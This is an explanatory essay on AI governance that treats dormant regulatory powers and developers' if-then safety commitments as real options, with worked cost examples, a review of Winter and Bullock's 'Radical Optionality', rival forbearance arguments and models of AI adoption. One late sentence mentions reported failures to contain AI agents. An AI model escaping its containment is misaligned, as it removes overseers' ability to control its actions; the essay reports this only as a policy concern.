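# Dormant regulatory powers and if-then safety commitments for AI as real options

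## Real options, dormant powers and if-then commitments

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take a costly action later, when the holder knows more. For example, an oil company can pay for drilling rights now and drill only if the surveys and the oil price turn out well. The word "real" distinguishes these options from financial options, which let investors buy or sell a security at a set price. The idea grew out of corporate finance. According to McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow's *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (2004), Stewart Myers suggested in 1977 that part of a firm's market value consists of options to buy more productive capacity in future. Economists have since applied the idea to factories, research programmes and environmental rules.

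Governments and AI developers both have to decide how to prepare for future AI models when nobody can say with confidence how dangerous those models will be. Strict rules are expensive if the danger never appears, but a legislature that starts drafting only once it has appeared may finish too late. One response is to prepare a measure now and hold it in reserve. A parliament can create a dormant authority, which is a legal power already in force that officials leave unused until a stated condition holds or someone decides to use it. A developer can make an if-then commitment, which is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has some dangerous capability. Either way, someone spends money and effort now to be able to act later. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much they spend, whether anyone can tell when the condition holds, and whether the people in charge then act.

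### The value of waiting

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates the basic logic with an imaginary widget factory. The factory can be built instantly for $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. The interest rate is 10 per cent. A firm that builds today spends $800 for widgets with an expected present value of $1,100, a gain of $300. The usual textbook rule is to build whenever the expected gain is positive.

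But the firm can also wait a year and build only if the price goes up. At $150 a widget the factory is worth $1,650, a gain of $850 over its cost. At $50 it is worth only $550, so the firm doesn't build. The expected gain is half of $850, or $425, which is worth $386 today because it comes a year late. Waiting therefore beats building now by $86, which is the value of being able to decide later. Pindyck also expresses this result by counting the lost option as a cost. Building today uses up the $386 option to wait, so the full cost is $800 plus $386, or $1,186, which is more than the factory is worth today.

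Waiting is the better choice only under certain conditions. The firm should build now if it could not build later, or if the factory cost less than $642, because then the year of lost sales would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. And if the firm could get its $800 back after a fall, it would have no loss to avoid by waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty* identifies three features that matter: the spending is at least partly irreversible, its rewards are uncertain, and the investor has some leeway over timing. When all three are strong, the value of waiting can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let both the benefits and the cost of a project fluctuate over time, and found that for reasonable values an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

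Environmental economists came to a similar idea from a different problem. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and in a separate paper Claude Henry, asked whether to develop a piece of wild land when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its wild state. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in two periods. A planner develops or preserves the land now, and learns at the start of the second period what each use is worth. Land already developed stays developed. Write B(1) for the second-period benefit of developed land and B(0) for the benefit of wild land. A planner who leaves the land alone and expects to learn can count on the better of the two uses, whichever it proves to be. A planner who simply plugs in today's averages counts only on the use that looks better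 now. The difference between the two valuations is the quasi-option value:

E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

where E stands for the expected, or average, value. It is never negative. Suppose developed land will be worth 10 for certain, and wild land 0 or 16 with even odds. On averages, development wins by 10 to 8. But a planner who waits and learns will get 16 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 13, so the quasi-option value is 3. The awkward name arose because "option value" already had another meaning in the field, one tied to people's dislike of risk. The quasi-option value does not depend on any such dislike.

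Fisher argues that this quantity is formally the same as the option value of Dixit and Pindyck. Postponing has value because the planner will learn something in the meantime and will still be free to act on it. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis likewise lists the opportunity to learn as a separate requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. AI policy does not meet that requirement automatically. A year's delay has value only if evidence arrives during that year, which requires someone to test models and report what they find.

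### Two irreversibilities

In the widget example, only the firm's own spending is irreversible, so the theory leans towards delay. Public policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, which Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, says "work in opposite directions". A rule that makes coal-burning power stations install scrubbers commits money that nobody can recover if the pollution turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But the pollution may itself be permanent, or nearly so. Preventing it early then brings what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, even where the policy fails an ordinary cost-benefit test.

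Both regulating AI and waiting to regulate it may have irreversible effects. A government that regulates cannot refund what was spent on compliance departments and a new regulator, or the value of products that never reached the market. If it waits, a developer may publish a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and nobody can then recall them. Regulation can also be hard to reverse politically. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (2023) cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that about two thirds of US regulations have never been updated since agencies first issued them. A rule that officials could in principle repeal may in practice be permanent. The economist Charles Sims counts such "political inflexibility" together with sunk costs, and writes that their combined effect is often larger than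 that of irreversible environmental damage.

Pindyck's 1998 model shows how strong the pull towards delay can be. Let θ be the yearly social cost of a unit of pollution, which drifts at random as tastes and technology change. Without uncertainty, a government should cut emissions once θ is high enough for the damage avoided to equal the cost of the cut. With uncertainty, that threshold goes up by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ is the positive root of

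½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0

and σ is the volatility of θ, α its trend and r the discount rate. Take no trend, a discount rate of 4 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent a year. Then γ is 2, the factor is also 2, and the government should hold off until the damage is double what would ordinarily justify action. More volatility pushes the factor higher still.

Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, explains that the sunk cost of policy matters more in this model, even though the pollution is also long-lived, because adopting the policy commits society to a whole future path of reductions, while a short delay adds only a short stretch of emissions. This argument works well for slow, cumulative harms, but not if a short delay can be ruinous. In some models Pindyck describes, a catastrophe occurs when pollution reaches an unknown level, and strong caution is optimal. In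 others, the risk of catastrophe rises only slowly with pollution, and either acting early or waiting can be better. Pindyck concludes that no general rule exists, and adds that the catastrophes in such models are "more or less assumed" rather than inferred from data. Applying the theory to AI requires the same kind of assumption, with less data to base it on.

A measure prepared in advance is attractive because it puts off most of the sunk cost of regulation and shortens the time in which harm can build up before anyone can respond.

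### How dormant authority and if-then commitments fit the theory

Each arrangement has the parts of an option. The premium is what someone gives up now to hold it. The trigger is the condition for bringing it into effect, and exercise means using the power or carrying out the promise. A financial option needs little more, because the market price is public and the holder acts alone. Public arrangements also need a monitor, who finds out whether the trigger has been met, and a decider, who has the authority to act on the finding. They may have an expiry date.

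| | Dormant authority | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | Passing the law, staffing a regulator able to use it, reporting duties on firms | Capability tests, security work and safeguards built before any model needs them |
| Trigger | A condition written into the statute, or an official's finding | A stated level of capability |
| Monitor | The regulator, usually relying on information from firms | The developer's own testers, sometimes with outside evaluators |
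| Decider | A minister or an agency, subject to the courts | The developer's management or board, or a regulator if the promise has legal force |
| Expiry | A sunset date, repeal, or none | Revision or withdrawal by the developer |

The standard account of if-then commitments is Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea the year before, adds to the promise that the developer will delay release, or even further development, until the safeguards are ready. The primer's running example is a model that could coach a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Developers usually put such promises into a safety framework, a published policy that links capability thresholds (triggers defined by what a model can do) to safeguards. By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published one. A regulator could enforce the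 same kind of rule by law.

The premium on an if-then commitment is the money spent preparing safeguards before they are needed. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams, including security, "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have one tier of safeguards ready by the time its models needed them. Anthropic would have wasted much of that money if the dangerous capability had never appeared, just as the buyer of any option can lose the premium.

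Good triggers are harder to define. Some laws use a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can count these, but the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A capability threshold is closer to the danger but much harder to measure, since the decisive experiment would often be slow or itself dangerous. Testers therefore mostly set easier tasks. If a model fails an easy task, they can argue that it is still far from being able to do the dangerous one. If it passes, they learn less, because the dangerous task is harder. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with safeguards introduced when tests suggest that the capability is near. This reduces the chance of a missed trigger, where no one acts although the danger is real, but leads to more false triggers, where someone acts although it is not.

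An if-then commitment also fits the definition of an option less neatly than a dormant authority does. An option leaves its holder free not to act, whereas a binding promise removes that freedom, by design, once the trigger condition holds. The closest financial comparison would be an option with a standing instruction to exercise it at a certain price. The developer may still never have to bear the full cost, if no model reaches the threshold, and can rewrite the promise as long as it is voluntary. Karnofsky suggests including an escape clause that releases the developer if a rival outside the arrangement is close to building a more capable model. The clause addresses a fair worry about careful companies losing a race to careless ones, but it also makes exercise depend partly on what competitors do.

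### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the value of a dormant power depends on whether it is exercised. The numbers, which could be in billions of dollars, are not estimates of any AI risk. A danger has a 0.2 probability of being real. If it is real and nobody acts, it causes harm of 200. Regulation costs 20 and, if it is in place in time, reduces the harm to 20. If the legislature starts writing a law only once the danger is plain, the law still costs 20 but comes late, and the harm is 120.

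| Policy | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 200 | 0 | 40 |
| Wait, then legislate slowly | 140 | 0 | 28 |
| Regulate now | 40 | 20 | 24 |
| Dormant power, always used correctly | 43 | 3 | 11 |

The dormant power carries a premium of 3 whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, the government uses the power in time and incurs a further 20 for the regulation and 20 in remaining harm. If it is not, the premium is the only cost. The expected cost is 11, less than half that of the next best policy. On these figures, the premium could rise to 16 before regulating at once became equally good.

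That last row, however, describes a government that never misses a real danger and never acts on a false one. Let q be the probability that the government uses the power when it is needed, and f the probability that it uses the power when there is no danger. If it misses the danger, it falls back on slow legislation. The expected cost is then

3 + 0.2 × [40q + 140(1 − q)] + 0.8 × 20f = 31 − 20q + 16f

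A power that nobody ever uses (q and f both zero) costs 31, which is worse than having no power and legislating slowly, because the premium brings no benefit.

We can split q into two factors, the chance that the monitor detects the danger and the chance that the decider is willing to act on the news. Suppose detection is 0.8 and f is 0.1. With a willingness of 0.6, q is 0.48 and the expected cost is 23.0, slightly better than regulating now. With a willingness of 0.5, q is 0.40 and the cost is 24.6, slightly worse. The break-even willingness is about 0.54. Regulating now is therefore still better if the monitor detects four dangers in five but ministers act on only half of its warnings. Even at a willingness of 0.6, raising the premium from 3 to 4 would eliminate the advantage over regulating now.

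Imperfect use also narrows the range of probabilities of danger over which a dormant power is the cheapest policy. If the government always uses the power correctly, that range is 3 to 85 per cent. With detection at 0.8, willingness at 0.6 and f at 0.1, it shrinks to between 10 and about 21 per cent. Below that range, the premium is not worth paying and slow legislation is enough, while above it the government should regulate at once.

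The comparison favours immediate regulation in one respect, because it assumes full enforcement. Suppose instead that, when the danger is real, regulators fail to enforce the rules one time in ten, so that the full harm of 200 occurs even though firms have still borne the cost of 20. The expected cost of regulating now then rises from 24 to 27.6, and a dormant power with willingness of 0.5 looks good again. Reluctance to use a power and reluctance to enforce a rule may well have the same political causes, so it would be unfair to count only one of them. The example favours the dormant power in other ways. It holds f fixed, although a government readier to act on true alarms would presumably also act on more false ones. It also assumes that slow legislation does eventually arrive.

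### What is not a real option

Almost any plan that proceeds in stages can easily be described as an option, and the description makes the plan look better because it adds a value for flexibility. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, object to this habit in business strategy. They argue that an option is valuable because its holder can stop after bad news, not because its holder pays in small instalments. A firm that calls its research project an option but never shuts it down still pays for the whole project, only more slowly, and any valuation that assumed it would stop is wrong.

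Stopping a project is hard even for well-managed firms. The holder of a share option cannot change the value of the share and can read its price every day, a situation Adner and Levinthal call "wait and see". A firm developing a new technology is instead in a world of "act and see", where its own work changes what is possible and every disappointing result suggests something else to try. The firm can prove that a project works by succeeding, but it can never prove that a failing project would not have succeeded with more time or in another market. Without an outside expiry date, the decision to stop is therefore always open to negotiation. At one high-technology firm, managers described a "death row" of projects that the company had formally marked for termination but that kept winning reprieves.

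AI developers face this asymmetry from the other side. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but as Karnofsky concedes in the Carnegie Endowment primer, it will probably never be possible to rule one out completely. Someone who would rather not act can nearly always ask for one more test. For a developer, carrying out an if-then commitment may mean shelving a model that has already cost a great deal, which is an abandonment decision in Adner and Levinthal's sense. They distinguish executives "holding the option" from project managers "being the option", who naturally see more promise in carrying on. A developer that sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides how to respond to the results is in both positions.

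Adner and Levinthal argue that the firm should fix the project's scope, success criteria and deadline when it makes the first investment, and should expect to lose some good discoveries as a result. McGrath and colleagues reply that this is far too narrow. By their count, the literature uses "real option" in four senses, from a component of a firm's total value to a rule of thumb for strategy, and Adner and Levinthal's test fits only part of one of them. Their more substantial objection is that criteria fixed at the start rest on what people knew then, and learning ought to change them. In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) answer that their critics treat the difficulty as a mere problem of implementation, and so overlook what a firm has to give up to abandon projects efficiently.

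The objection about learning has some force for AI. Karnofsky warned that many of the tests of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and a threshold that nobody may ever revise will soon measure the wrong thing. Still, the stricter test is more useful here, because the worked example depends on willingness to act, and people are most tempted to revise the criteria when acting becomes expensive. A developer could still apply what it learns by revising its thresholds on a fixed schedule or with an outsider's consent, but not while a particular model is waiting for release.

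*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), which models when companies should adopt AI, condenses Adner and Levinthal's warning into three requirements: a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful later decision about exercise. In the model, paying the premium for a pilot project is better than plain waiting only if the capability the pilot builds is worth more than it costs. Similarly, a regulator's budget buys an option only if it enables the regulator to do something it otherwise could not. A statute that grants an agency sweeping powers does little to meet this condition if nobody on the agency's staff can assess a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time).

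A government might promise to watch AI closely and legislate if needed, without settling how much the monitoring will cost, what findings would justify legislation, or when ministers must decide. The promise gives it no new right, since a legislature can always legislate. The plan may be sensible, but it is not an option by Adner and Levinthal's standard. In the worked example, it belongs in the row for slow legislation, at an expected cost of 28.

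## The case for preparing now and regulating later

A government's promise to watch AI and legislate if needed is worth more if the government also pays for the staff, information and legal groundwork it would need to act. *Radical Optionality* (2026), by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest argument for this spending. It recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently later.

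### Four assumptions and a long lead time

The argument starts from four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm they may cause or how best to respond. Their military importance means they will need some government oversight in any case. Governments need years to build institutions that could provide that oversight.

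Winter and Bullock do not defend the first assumption. They use the second to argue against writing detailed rules yet, citing the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They use the third to answer people who would leave AI to the market, arguing that hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons.

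The fourth assumption is why the argument favours preparing now instead of simply waiting. A regulator has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and obtain powers that are both flexible and lawful. Winter and Bullock expect that if officials begin only when the danger is unmistakable, it will be too late for a proportionate response. A government caught unprepared might also regulate harshly and badly, so AI companies have their own reasons to want a competent regulator.

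Many of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend concern information. Developers would publish their safety policies, send more sensitive details to a government office in confidence, and later submit to audits. The burden can be small. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. Employees would also get legal protection for reporting serious dangers, even where nobody had broken a law. As an example of such a danger, Winter and Bullock cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. A company could probably have released such a model without warning and stayed within the law.

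Governments would also pay more for technical staff, hire them faster and keep a reserve of private-sector experts on call. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing body, a firm legal basis and more money. The center has about a tenth of its British counterpart's funding. Federal security standards would help developers protect their model weights, because a government cannot control how a model is used once a foreign power has stolen it.

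Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a rule covers. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the $100 million threshold without waiting for a new law.

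The proposals on this list would mainly give a government knowledge, with very little new authority to act. Winter and Bullock call for flexible legal authorities and mention if-then rules as one kind, but none of their concrete proposals would let an official stop a release or order a safeguard. A government that adopted the whole list could draft a better law sooner, but would still have to pass it. In the earlier worked example, a head start that costs 3 is better than slow legislation without one only if it reduces the harm under the late law from 120 to below 105. To be better than regulating at once, it would have to reduce the harm to below 85.

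### How much spending the argument justifies

Winter and Bullock say that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this kind of preparation because public money is trivial compared with the stakes. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify a measure's cost "a thousand times over in expectation".

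They give too little support for this calculation. For a programme with a 5 per cent chance of success to return a thousand times its cost on average, success must be worth 20,000 times the cost. A $1 billion programme would have to produce $20 trillion of benefit if it succeeded. The importance of AI does not guarantee a benefit that large, because the benefit depends on how much the programme changes the outcome.

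Suppose AI carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the United States. At $10 million a life, a figure that US agencies commonly use, and with about 340 million people, the expected loss is $34 trillion. Now take a programme with a 5 per cent chance of removing one hundredth of that risk. Its expected benefit is $17 billion, so it would be well worth $1 billion but not $20 billion. For a $1 billion programme with the same chance of success to return a thousand times its cost, success would have to remove nearly three fifths of the risk. Counting foreigners or future generations would raise the estimated benefits, but we would still need to ask what each measure achieves.

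In the model in Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on lowering a single risk of extinction, and they care only about their own lives. The baseline assumes a 1 per cent risk over ten years, half of which money could remove. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Society should then spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, or 8.3 per cent if the risk is 0.5 per cent. When Jones draws the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges, the average is above 8 per cent, and in most cases it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, which is roughly $290 billion a year for the United States.

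Jones's model supports spending on a scale that no government has considered, but the best amount drops to zero if any of the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of money falls to a fifth of its baseline value. Jones chose the baseline values as plausible and did not estimate them from data. The spending in the model also reduces risk directly, whereas a regulator's budget does so only if someone eventually uses what it bought. Money is not the only constraint. Winter and Bullock themselves describe slow government hiring and private salaries that can be orders of magnitude higher than public ones. Political capital is scarcer still, and a minister who uses it up on a reporting law may have none left when the government has to stop an AI model.

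### Objections, and the missing emergency powers

Winter and Bullock consider the worry that a government with new powers will start to find unnecessary uses for them. They admit that they cannot rule this out, but answer that elected politicians should oversee the agencies and that reporting duties and hiring reforms are hard to abuse. This is a fair defence of the measures on their list. It works less well for the stronger powers that would make the package a real option, because a regulator with the power to halt releases could use it on a harmless one.

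Flexibility can also weaken democratic control. An agency that skips public consultation can move faster, but the public loses a chance to object. The US Supreme Court has also been limiting how much rule-making power Congress may delegate. Winter and Bullock accept that a balance is necessary, but argue that an unprepared state is more likely to end up with something far less democratic, such as a crash programme to nationalise AI development.

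Supporters of preparing now and regulating later concede less to people who would rely on private governance. Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed that competing private bodies regulate AI developers. Both schemes still need a capable public office to license those bodies. A consortium of companies might well write better standards than a government could, but it would have no legal means of forcing a member to follow them when billions of dollars were at stake.

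The hardest objection is that a government may use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents. Winter and Bullock find this largely persuasive, which is why they did not recommend wider emergency powers, such as an expanded Defense Production Act, the law that lets a US president direct private industry. AI governance researchers had long focused on such powers because a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, or an AI system out of control, would call for fast executive action. But during the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, Winter and Bullock thought the government was abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for taking a lawful position in a contract negotiation. The steps it took or threatened were cutting the company out of defence supply chains and forcing it to alter a model, both of which a government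 might still need to do in a real emergency.

They offer no solution, although they suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Leaving emergency powers off the list avoids creating new ones but doesn't affect those already in force. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The omission also has a drawback, because a government without fast powers will exercise its option slowly.

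In July, Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument, and two readers' comments on it raise problems that the essay doesn't resolve. One reader pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June that, by the reader's account, ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, and doubted that an agency without that independence could build an expert staff. The other liked the idea of building capacity separately from using it, but thought that deciding when to use it would be the harder problem. Winter and Bullock don't specify a trigger or who must act on it.

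### The same theory against legislating

In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) draws nearly the opposite advice from option theory. Regulators already hold a "regulatory real option", Rinehart says: they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. Rinehart also counts more than 500 U.S. federal regulations, standards and other documents already relevant to AI, on top of consumer protection law and the power to recall products.

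The legislature is in the same position as the firm in the widget factory example, and waiting helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but does not explain who would do the detecting or how it would be funded. Someone would have to test models and make companies report, which is most of what Winter and Bullock want. Rinehart also observes that the regulator's option leaves companies uncertain about future rules. Holding the option therefore burdens them even when the government spends nothing.

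The International Center for Law & Economics made a similar case to the White House in 2025 under the name "strategic forbearance". It wants agencies to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they collect evidence through waivers and pilot schemes. It also wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop and train models. Winter and Bullock oppose removing state laws before a federal replacement exists, because that would leave governments with fewer choices.

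ICLE's model is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004. ICLE says the law barred safety regulations for commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. The Federal Aviation Administration continued to license launches, investigate accidents and protect the public on the ground, and passengers had to give informed consent. ICLE credits this restraint with helping to create an industry of reusable rockets and private space stations. But companies developed reusable rockets largely to launch satellites and cargo, which passenger safety rules would not have affected.

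The space law is a kind of dormant authority, with an accident as its trigger. That was tolerable because the people at risk were a few volunteers who had read the warnings. A dangerous AI model could harm people who never agreed to the risk, and the first incident could be very large. Another of ICLE's examples supports Winter and Bullock more than it supports ICLE, because it shows how slowly a regulator can act, which is a reason not to wait for a crisis to start building one. In January 2018 General Motors asked the US road safety agency to exempt a self-driving car from rules written for human drivers. The agency took 15 months to ask for public comment, and still had not decided when the company withdrew the request in 2020.

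Some opponents of early legislation ask for better evidence without using option theory. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who argued that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, do use option theory. They treat AI regulation as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, but still conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution. Writers who use the theory can reach different conclusions because they disagree about which mistake would be harder to undo.

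### What the economic models assume

Two economic models show how much depends on the way society learns about danger. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to its capability, and some sectors cannot switch back. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming. As long as none happens, μ falls:

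dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if there is one. In their example μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Twenty quiet years reduce μ to about 8 per cent, and forty reduce it to about 3.

A planner should let a sector switch once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from getting stuck:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − h) + (D − α)N/(ρ − g)]

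Here N and O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and g and h are their growth rates. The new technology's advantage in the sector is α, its damage after a disaster is D, the chance that the sector cannot switch back is η, and the discount rate is ρ. The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows. Suppose half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back after a disaster, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

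Although it seems odd, a better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with the technology's power. As g approaches ρ, the last term in the inequality becomes very large. A short delay also sacrifices little when so much of the benefit lies far in the future. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the output the technology produces.

Without regulation, companies would adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a ban on use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Unlike a dormant power, such a ban applies from the start and is lifted as evidence of safety accumulates. Actual adoption was far less restrained, with ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months of its release.

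Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, traces the advice to adopt AI slowly to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people will learn of the danger over time even if nobody uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through use, and sooner if more people use the technology.

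Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, a loss of 4, with the second period's values discounted by a tenth. A planner who can learn nothing should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner can then withdraw it, adopting is worthwhile up to about 39 per cent, because the information justifies taking a greater risk in the first period.

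If adoption is permanent, the planner has to be more careful. On the same figures, with a 27 per cent probability of harm, the best choice is to start at about 45 per cent of full scale, which is enough to learn something without committing everyone. Gans compares each case with a world in which no learning is possible. An optimist here is a planner who would adopt on today's averages, and a pessimist is one who would not.

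| How society learns | If adoption can be reversed | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Adopt faster | Optimists go slower, pessimists faster |
| Lab learning | No change | Optimists go slower, pessimists do not change |

Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Testers can learn a good deal in a laboratory about whether a model gives useful advice on weapons, but they cannot learn there how a generation of pupils will change its study habits, because, as Gans notes, people adapt to a technology in ways that a trial may not capture. The economic models therefore support restraint where testing is informative and the damage would be permanent, and release where people can learn only through use and mistakes are reversible. Neither model is very reassuring about a danger that is permanent and appears only in use. Gans concentrates on job losses, misinformation and cyber threats,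 and does not model a catastrophe whose first sign is the event that causes most of the damage.

Gans treats investment in the capacity to limit harm as insurance, an idea close to Winter and Bullock's. If society learns in the laboratory and adoption is permanent, this insurance makes faster adoption more attractive, which gives some support to Winter and Bullock's claim that safety and innovation need not conflict. If society learns by doing and can reverse course, the insurance weakens the case for adopting quickly in order to learn, because there is less harm to discover.

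### When preparation may be too little

Winter and Bullock write that their strategy of preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers to the public are already appearing. People who favour a ban or a strict licensing system think that this point has come, or that governments will not recognise it in time. In August 2026 LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, joined the Center for Strategic and International Studies to discuss recent failures to contain AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The essay includes no test for whether such failures meet the condition.

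The long lead time also means that the regulator may not be ready when it is needed. If a competent regulator takes five years to build and the dangerous model arrives in three, the government will have paid most of the premium and still have no option to exercise. A cruder rule that needs few experts, such as a temporary ban on releasing certain models, might protect people better during those years. Winter and Bullock, however, doubt that strict controls would reduce catastrophic risk in the long run, because they expect authoritarian states to continue the research.

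Bullock accepts that radical optionality does not go far enough for anyone confident that strict regulation is worth the harm to innovation, but thinks such people should still prefer it to the status quo. The essay also argues that a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance of adoption soon, so the treaty's supporters lose nothing by backing better reporting and staffing in the meantime. This assumes that the two campaigns do not compete, but politicians who have just passed a reporting law may feel that they have dealt with AI.

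Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, argued in 2024 that a dangerous capability should trigger regulation, rather than proof of a catastrophe, since the purpose of a policy is to prevent one. Testers might find such a capability before anyone has used it to do harm. But if legislators wait until a model has the capability and then need 24 months to pass a law, they may be too late.

### Writing the trigger into law

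One way to avoid the delay is to pass the law first. *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany's commentary for Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*, proposes statutes that legislators would enact now and that would take effect automatically when AI develops in a particular way. Some would have a simple trigger. Others would use a sliding scale, with tighter rules for more powerful models, or a decision tree with a different policy on each branch. For instance, extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich would begin if jobs disappeared, while workers would get better sick leave if employment grew. Companies would know in advance which rules to expect, and legislators would have to think about outcomes they now avoid discussing.

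Skladany welcomes the developers' own if-then commitments but considers them insufficient, because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties and let private companies decide how much safety is enough. Trigger laws already exist in other areas. *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a Financial Times article that makes the same proposal, mentions state laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control that take effect only when some other event occurs.

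Those precedents suggest that a reliable trigger would be harder to write for AI. When a state law depends on a court ruling, everyone can see whether the court has ruled. Job losses are also public, but a recession could cause them and trigger the law by mistake. For powerful models, Skladany suggests "a predetermined AI benchmark", which leaves open who would run the test and what would happen when models outgrow it. Legislators could amend the law, as Skladany says, but Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count, and the cost threshold in California's vetoed bill would have been out of date within months.

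*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, 2024, quoted in Transformer) proposes a looser approach, a "blueprint" that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. People who disagree about whether a capability will ever appear may still agree on what to do if it does, and agreement is easier before anyone knows which companies will bear the cost. The paper also holds that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. That standard covers only one of the two irreversibilities, since leaving a dangerous model on sale can also be highly committal.

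A list of possible responses does not oblige anyone to choose one. Transformer proposes requiring developers to write their own if-then commitments and keep them, with government guidance on the content, because nobody yet knows enough about dangerous capabilities to set the thresholds in a statute. Legislators could pass this requirement now, and it would give a regulator something to enforce when a threshold was crossed, though each developer would choose its own threshold.

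## Biological-weapons safeguards triggered in 2025 and 2026

The three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, set thresholds for AI help with biological weapons before any legislature required them to. Between May and August 2025, each released a model under extra safeguards because of its threshold. These releases are the clearest cases so far of developers carrying out if-then commitments, although none had established that its model had crossed its threshold.

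### From threshold to safeguard

A safety framework starts from a threat model, which is an account of how someone could use an AI model to do serious harm. In Karnofsky's example in the Carnegie Endowment primer, someone who wants to produce a chemical or biological weapon but lacks the knowledge would normally need an expert adviser. A model that could replace the adviser would greatly increase the number of people able to make a serious attempt. The threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough that the attempt has a substantial chance of succeeding.

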